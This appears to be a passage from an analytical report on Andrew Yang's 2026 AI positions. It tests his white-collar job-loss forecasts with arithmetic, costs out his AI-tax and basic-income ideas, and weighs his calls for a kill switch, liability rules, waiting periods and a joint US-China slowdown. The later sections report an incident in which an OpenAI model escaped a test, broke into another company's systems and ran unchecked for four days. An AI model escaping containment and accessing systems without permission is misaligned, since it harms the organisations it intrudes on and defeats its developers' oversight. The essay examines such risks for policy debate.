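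Herrera (2026), in *Andrew Yang says the next startup wave isn't building AI*, cited a later, higher estimate from Goldman Sachs that the country was losing 16,000 jobs a month to AI. The economist Joseph Politano linked AI to the loss of 200,000 creative jobs over four years, according to International Business Times' *Former Democratic Presidential Candidate Makes Bombshell Claims About Dangers Of AI* (2026). The table converts these figures to monthly rates and compares them with the rates needed for Yang's forecasts to come true. It treats "millions" as two million, the smallest number that fits the word, and "several years" as five.

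| Estimate or forecast | Jobs | Period | Jobs per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job cuts due to AI (JPMorgan Chase) | 55,000 | 2025 | 4,600 |
| Creative jobs (Politano) | 200,000 | 4 years | 4,200 |
| Jobs lost to AI (Goldman Sachs) | – | 2026 | 16,000 |
| Yang, "millions" | 2 million | 18 months | 111,000 |
| Yang, 20% of white-collar jobs | 14 million | 5 years | 233,000 |

At the Goldman Sachs rate, AI would remove about 290,000 jobs in 18 months, a seventh of the smallest number Yang's forecast could mean. The rate could still climb, since it is already several times the 2025 figure and companies take time to reorganise around a new tool. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because employers' stated reasons miss the jobs they leave unfilled. But differences in counting can't easily explain a sevenfold gap with Yang's forecast.

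Some AI executives have made forecasts similar to Yang's. Angelo (2026), in *Ex-presidential candidate Andrew Yang says it's time to 'stop taxing labor'*, reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought AI could raise unemployment to 20 percent, and that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, expected AI to be able to replace most white-collar work within 18 months. These executives know what their systems can do, but they also benefit when customers and investors believe the systems are that capable.

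By November 2026, nine months after the post, economists were still writing about mass job loss as a possibility. That month the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research group, called the pace and size of the losses uncertain in *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*. Yang had not softened his view. He said on the British podcast Triggernometry that AI "is going to wipe out millions of white-collar jobs" and would "decimate" media and the arts, but the remarks International Business Times quoted include no deadline.

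### What would confirm the forecast

The deadline for Yang's forecast in "The End of the Office" falls between February and August 2027. The number of white-collar jobs is a better test of the forecast than the number of people who lose their jobs, because American employers lay off more than a million people in an ordinary month and most of them find other work. (JPMorgan's figure of 1.2 million for all of 2025 covers only the cuts that employers announced.) It also reflects the graduates whom companies never hired. If Yang is right, the number of white-collar jobs should fall from about 70 million to 68 million or fewer by August 2027.

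Unemployment was 4.4 percent in February 2026, when Yang published the post, and employers shed 91,000 jobs that month. Two million more people out of work would raise the rate by about 1.2 points, to 5.6 percent. The rate would rise less if some of those laid off took worse jobs, as Yang expects. One of his friends was considering a job that paid 80 percent less than his old one.

An ordinary recession could produce the same figures, but productivity would help distinguish it from job loss caused by AI. If AI is replacing workers, companies should produce as much as before with fewer people, so output per hour should rise quickly while wages shrink as a share of national income. In a recession, output falls along with employment. A falling wage share is weaker evidence on its own, since it can also fall when profits rise for reasons unrelated to staffing.

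If white-collar employment is still close to 70 million in August 2027 and graduates are doing no worse than before, Yang's forecast of millions of job losses within 18 months will have been wrong. He could still defend his larger forecast, because "several years" has no end date. If it means five years, 2.8 million white-collar jobs would have to disappear each year for that forecast to come true.

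### Taxing AI instead of labour

Yang's main proposal in 2026 was to move taxes from workers to AI. He argued on CNBC in March that taxes discourage whatever they fall on, so a government that wants companies to keep employing people should "stop taxing labor". In June he called for a tax on AI and robots to fund payroll tax cuts and retraining, according to Hoodline. Two months earlier, however, he had told Prof G Markets that government retraining schemes worked for between 0 and 15 percent of participants.

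Yang would also use the money from AI to fund a UBI. On Hard Fork he suggested giving every American about $1,200 a month, $200 more than the Freedom Dividend, and funding it with an AI tax instead of the VAT. In August he proposed $15,000 for families, close to what one person would receive in a year at $1,200 a month, according to Scripps News' *Andrew Yang proposes $15K for families as AI transforms US economy* (2026).

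The UBI would cost $3.4 trillion a year, at $1,200 a month for each of the 236 million adult citizens in Pomerleau's estimate of the Freedom Dividend. Yang praised Amodei for suggesting a 3 percent "token tax" on the units of text that AI companies sell, though he thought the rate might be too low. That rate would raise far too little to fund the UBI. Yang expects the American economy to grow past $100,000 a person, and 3 percent of that is $3,000, so the tax would not cover a $14,400 annual payment even if every dollar in the economy were an AI sale. Microsoft's AI business was bringing in $37 billion a year when Hoodline wrote about it, and 3 percent of that is less than $5 for each adult citizen.

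Taxing labour less would widen the gap. Angelo pointed out that individual income tax raised $2.6 trillion in 2025, more than half of federal revenue. A partial cut is much more realistic, since people earning $100,000 or less paid only about 15 percent of the total, or some $390 billion. Yang seems open to a partial cut. In VladTV's *Andrew Yang* interview in June, he agreed with Amazon founder Jeff Bezos that the bottom half of Americans should pay no income tax.

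Zak Kidd, founder of the AI company AskHumans, also raised a practical objection, telling Angelo that it is hard to separate the AI's contribution to a piece of work from the human's. He would rather tax each task that a humanoid robot takes over from a person, such as cleaning a hotel room. His objection applies more to a tax on replacing workers than to a token tax, since AI companies already meter what they sell. But a token tax falls equally on a hospital that uses AI to help its doctors and a bank that uses it to replace its analysts.

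### Cash or jobs

Galloway liked basic income but thought paying it to everyone, including people like himself, made it politically hopeless. Yang said he would be delighted with a negative income tax instead, under which the government tops up low incomes. He suggested a threshold of $35,000 for each adult and estimated the cost in the middle hundreds of billions of dollars a year, depending on the threshold chosen.

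That estimate looks low given his own forecast. If 14 million office workers lost their jobs and had no other income, topping them up to $35,000 would cost $490 billion a year, not counting payments to people who are already poor. A full top-up also removes the reason to take a low-paid job, because someone who earns $20,000 ends up with the same $35,000 as someone who earns nothing. Economists usually avoid this by withdrawing the payment gradually as earnings rise, which costs more.

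Gene Sperling, who worked on Bill Clinton's 1992 campaign and later served as a White House economic adviser, argued in *On AI* in November (Sperling 2026) that Silicon Valley had promoted UBI as a way to accept permanently higher joblessness, and that the newer "AI dividends" repeat the mistake. He wants full employment to be the goal instead. Yang agrees that a cheque can't replace a job, which also gives people structure, purpose and company. He told Hard Fork that people with money would start businesses, charities and sewing clubs that provide those things. He also said there that government-guaranteed jobs, which Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed to him in 2020, would be paternalistic and dehumanising.

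Their disagreement depends partly on the forecast. If most displaced workers can find new jobs within a year or two, Sperling's goal is achievable and a permanent payment to everyone is an expensive way to help them. If AI can also do the new jobs, full employment would require the government to create work, and Yang's doubts about that matter more. Herrera reported that by June Yang had also become less confident that Washington would ever deliver a UBI, and was promoting companies that lower the cost of living.

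Some measures would be useful whether or not Yang's forecast is right. Yang has advised policymakers to subsidise companies that hire young people, though Galloway asked why a 35-year-old single mother looking for her first job should get less help. In an interview with Hard Fork co-host Casey Newton, an economist named Edwards argued against the idea of an AI jobs collapse but still wanted better unemployment insurance and health coverage, grants to help people move for work, and a higher estate tax. While the forecast is unsettled, unemployment insurance has an advantage over Yang's larger schemes because its cost rises only if people lose their jobs.

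## Yang's later calls to regulate and slow AI

By the autumn of 2026, Yang was also warning about AI systems that break into other people's computers, a danger that unemployment insurance does not address. In September he called for a kill switch (a required means of slowing or shutting down an AI system), liability rules and waiting periods. In November he urged the United States and China to slow down together.

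### From deepfakes to rogue systems

After the pause letter, Yang again called for a regulator. In June 2023 he told POLITICO that he wanted a federal agency for AI and was still hopeful Congress could stay ahead of the technology, despite 25 years of failing to regulate the industry. He sounded less patient by the following February. *Andrew Yang warns US 'not doing enough' to prepare for AI's impact* (Miller, 2024) quoted him on deepfakes, videos in which AI makes real people appear to say or do things they never did. Yang described AI as a set of tools and said there was "nothing intrinsically positive or negative about tools".

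That view suits fraud and fake videos, where a person decides to do the harm and the law can go after that person. But it doesn't justify a kill switch, which a government needs only if a system might do something that neither its maker nor its user intended. Yang's 2026 demands therefore rest on a different idea of what AI is.

In September 2024, Yang interviewed Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and author, on his Forward Podcast. According to IVN's *Gary Marcus on AI Regulation* (2024), they discussed the dangers an unchecked AI industry poses to consumers and democracy. Marcus thought Congress had largely failed and that too many of its AI bills were self-serving. Those were Marcus's opinions, so the episode is better evidence of whom Yang was listening to than of what Yang himself wanted done.

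Yang was saying much the same about Washington by March 2026. On a podcast transcribed in StationLM's *Moonshots with Peter Diamandis*, he said that "DC is on a multi decade tape delay" while the rate of change kept accelerating. In June he criticised political leaders again at Fortune Brainstorm Tech, a business conference. ABC7 News' *Andrew Yang calls out Silicon Valley, Democratic leaders over AI, 2024 election* reported that he also complained that technology leaders were going "all in" on maximising their gains with the public "on the outside looking in".

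Yang's low opinion of Washington creates a problem for his proposals. A shutdown order is useful only if officials recognise a dangerous system and act within hours or days, and he thinks they are decades behind.

### The slowdown debate of 2026

In July 2026 Sam Altman acknowledged a "significant security incident" in which an OpenAI model had escaped a test and broken into another company's systems, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). The next day Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

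The argument drew much more attention in September, when Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that neither company was acting responsibly. Fortune (2026) reported that the post received more than 150 million views within days. Dario Amodei of Anthropic then published an essay asking the leading companies to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk expressed similar views.

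PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026) reported on 14 September that President Trump had rejected the calls for more oversight. Four days later, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order to explore an AI kill switch. He said he was acting because Trump was doing nothing, according to Digital Journal's *California governor signs order to explore AI 'kill switch'* (2026).

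Yang's demands that month were far less unusual than signing the pause letter had been in 2023. A bill in Congress already contained one of them, and the heads of the largest AI laboratories were also asking for a slowdown.

### What the three measures would do

The AI Kill Switch Act is the clearest guide to how the first measure could work. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of any system capable of catastrophic harm.

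The bill would cover few companies. A lawyer at Reed Smith said in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that it is aimed at the developers of frontier models and the first firms to build systems on them, and only those that took in at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous year. That should reassure ordinary businesses that use AI, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. The OpenAI model in the July incident had not been released, and a well-funded laboratory with nothing yet on sale could train a similar one without coming near the threshold.

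A kill switch also works only on computers that someone can find and control. A developer can turn off a model that runs solely in its own data centres. But some companies publish a model's weights, the internal numbers that make it work, and then anyone with enough hardware can run a copy that no developer can recall. When Lieu pressed Congress to pass the bill within the year, he told CNBC that "advanced closed-weight models", the kind a switch can reach, were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

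FLI had already asked for liability rules in 2023, among other lasting measures, and the July incident strengthened the case for them. *AI models are escaping their cages* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, noted that the same acts by a human "would be a felony". Criminal liability generally requires a person who intended the act, and in a case like this there may be none. Strict liability would make the developer pay for the damage anyway, which gives it a reason to spend money on precautions.

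The incentive weakens as the possible damage grows, because a company can't pay more than it owns. A developer worth $1 trillion loses everything whether it causes $1 trillion of damage or $50 trillion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster. Liability works well against fraud and hacking but poorly against the catastrophes Coxon and Amodei had in mind.

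Waiting periods are the hardest of the three to judge, because the term covers two quite different rules. A government could make a company wait before it releases a finished model, or before it starts training the next one. Suppose each model takes six months to train and a company trains them one after another. With no waiting period, it finishes the fourth model in month 24. If it must hold each model back for three months but can keep training in the meantime, the fourth reaches the public in month 27. If it has to wait three months between one training run and the next, there are three waits before the fourth model is done, and it arrives in month

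4 × 6 + 3 × 3 = 33

The first rule adds a total delay of three months, however many models the company trains. It gives outsiders time to test each model, but it barely slows development, and it would not have prevented the July incident, which happened before release. The second rule would slow AI down because it adds a delay with every generation.

### "The genie is out of the bottle"

Yang wrote those words in "The End of the Office" in February 2026. If he meant that nobody can influence AI any more, they are hard to reconcile with his demand for waiting periods seven months later.

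He probably meant something narrower. The post was about office work, and companies already had the models he was worried about. Futurism's *Yang Drain* quotes his fear that people would feel "like serfs to AI overlords", a complaint about who gets the money and power. Rules about future models wouldn't take the existing ones away from employers, so on this reading he could consistently ask for limits on the next generation. Events in July and September also gave him reasons to change his mind that he didn't have in February.

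A smaller tension remains in Yang's November interview on Triggernometry, where he urged a slowdown but also repeated his forecast about white-collar jobs and said AI would "supplant the higher-order thinking of a whole generation", according to International Business Times. His call for a slowdown and his predictions are consistent if today's models are enough to do that damage, or if he expects nobody to listen. But if the damage depends on better models, a successful slowdown would postpone it, and his forecast ought to allow for that.

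### The "polluted" internet

Yang went well beyond the evidence in September when he claimed that OpenAI's systems had "polluted" the internet with self-replicating code. The conservative site Townhall published a rebuttal on 18 September, *Andrew Yang Says AI Has 'Polluted' the Internet* (Bolt, 2026), with a headline that goes on to object that the technology doesn't work that way.

Self-replicating code, such as a computer worm, copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. OpenAI instead disclosed that a model had got into other organisations' systems without permission. A model of that size needs specialised hardware, and it acts on other machines by sending them instructions from the computers it runs on, so the instructions stop when the developer stops the model. The model may leave altered files behind, but they don't spread by themselves.

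Yang's claim would need evidence that copies were still spreading after the test ended, and unauthorised access isn't evidence of that. He may have confused what the model did with what people fear a later one could do. The rebuttal's headline is right about the incident, but it would be too strong as a statement about AI in general. A system that can get into other companies' computers might also be able to write a worm, if someone asked for one or if it served a goal the system was pursuing.

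Yang's mistaken claim undermines his main proposal, a kill switch. The switch can stop a model in a data centre, but it can't remove code that is already copying itself across the internet. If the internet were polluted with such code, the country would need a very large clean-up instead.

### "10% chance we kill everyone"

On Triggernometry Yang also used the phrase "10% chance we kill everyone". He was more likely paraphrasing AI developers than giving his own estimate, since "we" fits people who build the systems and the number was in the news. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported in September that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic (work on making AI systems do what people intend), put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent. Hubinger added that the company had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under human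 control.

Quoting the line as Yang's forecast would therefore be a mistake. He was repeating a developer's estimate without necessarily endorsing it, and in 2023 he had doubted that AGI was near.

The estimate is a judgement, since there is no record of past extinctions to count. Some people took Hubinger's post for marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. But Axios pointed out that influential figures had given similar numbers for years. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, has put the risk at 10 to 20 percent. Such estimates don't establish how large the danger is, but they make it harder to dismiss Yang as an alarmist outsider, because people at the companies are more worried than he has usually been.

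### Can developers vouch for their systems?

Yang has argued since 2023 that AI companies can't regulate themselves, because even the developers don't fully understand what they have built. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said in September that the companies can. The July incident is good evidence for Yang's view.

OpenAI's precautions failed during a test, which is when a developer is supposed to find such problems safely. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the company's models then "roamed the internet unchecked for four days". The incident is enough to show that developers' word alone is a poor guarantee, though we can't infer from one case how often they misjudge their own systems.

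Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for controlling superintelligence also supports Yang, though less directly. Nobody has built superintelligence yet, so the admission is a reason to set up outside checks before it arrives, not to shut anything down today.

The four days show why someone might need to stop a system quickly, but they also show the limits of a kill switch. A switch doesn't help until somebody notices the problem and decides to use it, so without good monitoring it is much less useful than it sounds.

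Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models was the need for defences against other AI, including rogue agents (quoted in Willison, 2026). He also warned against letting this become "an excuse for recklessness". His argument holds only if the defending models are trustworthy, and OpenAI had lost control of one of its models that same summer.

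### Can a slowdown work without China?

Johnson also objected that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted laboratories held accountable for what they create but also thought it important to stay ahead. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) makes the same argument as Johnson in its title.

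Yang once talked in similar terms, warning in a November 2019 debate about losing an "AI arms race". In *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, Pascal and Hwang (2019) opened with his remarks as an example and recommended a mix of competition and cooperation instead. His November 2026 call for the two countries to slow down and manage the risks together is much closer to their position than to his old one.

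Of his three measures, the objection clearly applies only to waiting periods, which depend on what China does. The United States can require a kill switch in its own data centres without giving up much speed, and it can make any company that sells AI to Americans, including a Chinese one, liable for damage.

The disagreement about those can be put in a simple formula. Let *p* be the chance that China slows down if the United States does. Let *G* be what the United States gains by slowing down rather than racing if China also slows, and *L* what it loses by slowing down if China races on. Slowing down is the better choice when *p* × *G* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*, which means when

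*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

If the loss from slowing down alone would be twice the gain from slowing down together, Washington should slow down only if it thinks the chance that China will follow is greater than two in three. People who fear a catastrophe think the gain is enormous, so a small chance is enough for them. Johnson and Leavy think the loss is large and the chance is close to zero. A short waiting period reduces the loss because China has less time to catch up, and an agreement that each side can check raises the chance that China will follow. Yang's call for a joint slowdown is in effect an attempt to raise that chance, so it answers his critics better than the 2023 letter did.

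People disagree about how high *p* is. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive, called the belief that China would not slow down "complete BS" in CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), however, wrote in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that the two countries were not ready to slow down but still had plenty to talk about. Before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reported that each country saw the other as the obstacle.

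By early November the two governments had held an official dialogue on AI and agreed to make it a regular mechanism. Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* said it had been described as their first, although American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024. The writer, who favours cooperation, saw the greatest need for it in safety, crisis communication, technical standards and research. The dialogue is progress on the part of Yang's request that concerns managing risks, but it does not slow AI development.

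The harder part may be agreeing on which country gets to stay ahead. The Chinese experts Qi interviewed for Global Times, a state newspaper, thought that Amodei and his opponents in Washington both wanted to contain China. If both countries slowed down by the same amount, the United States would keep whatever lead it had, which Beijing has little reason to accept. If the terms let China catch up first, Johnson's objection would be stronger. A joint slowdown needs terms that both governments prefer to racing, and Yang's appeal for cooperation does not settle what those terms would be.
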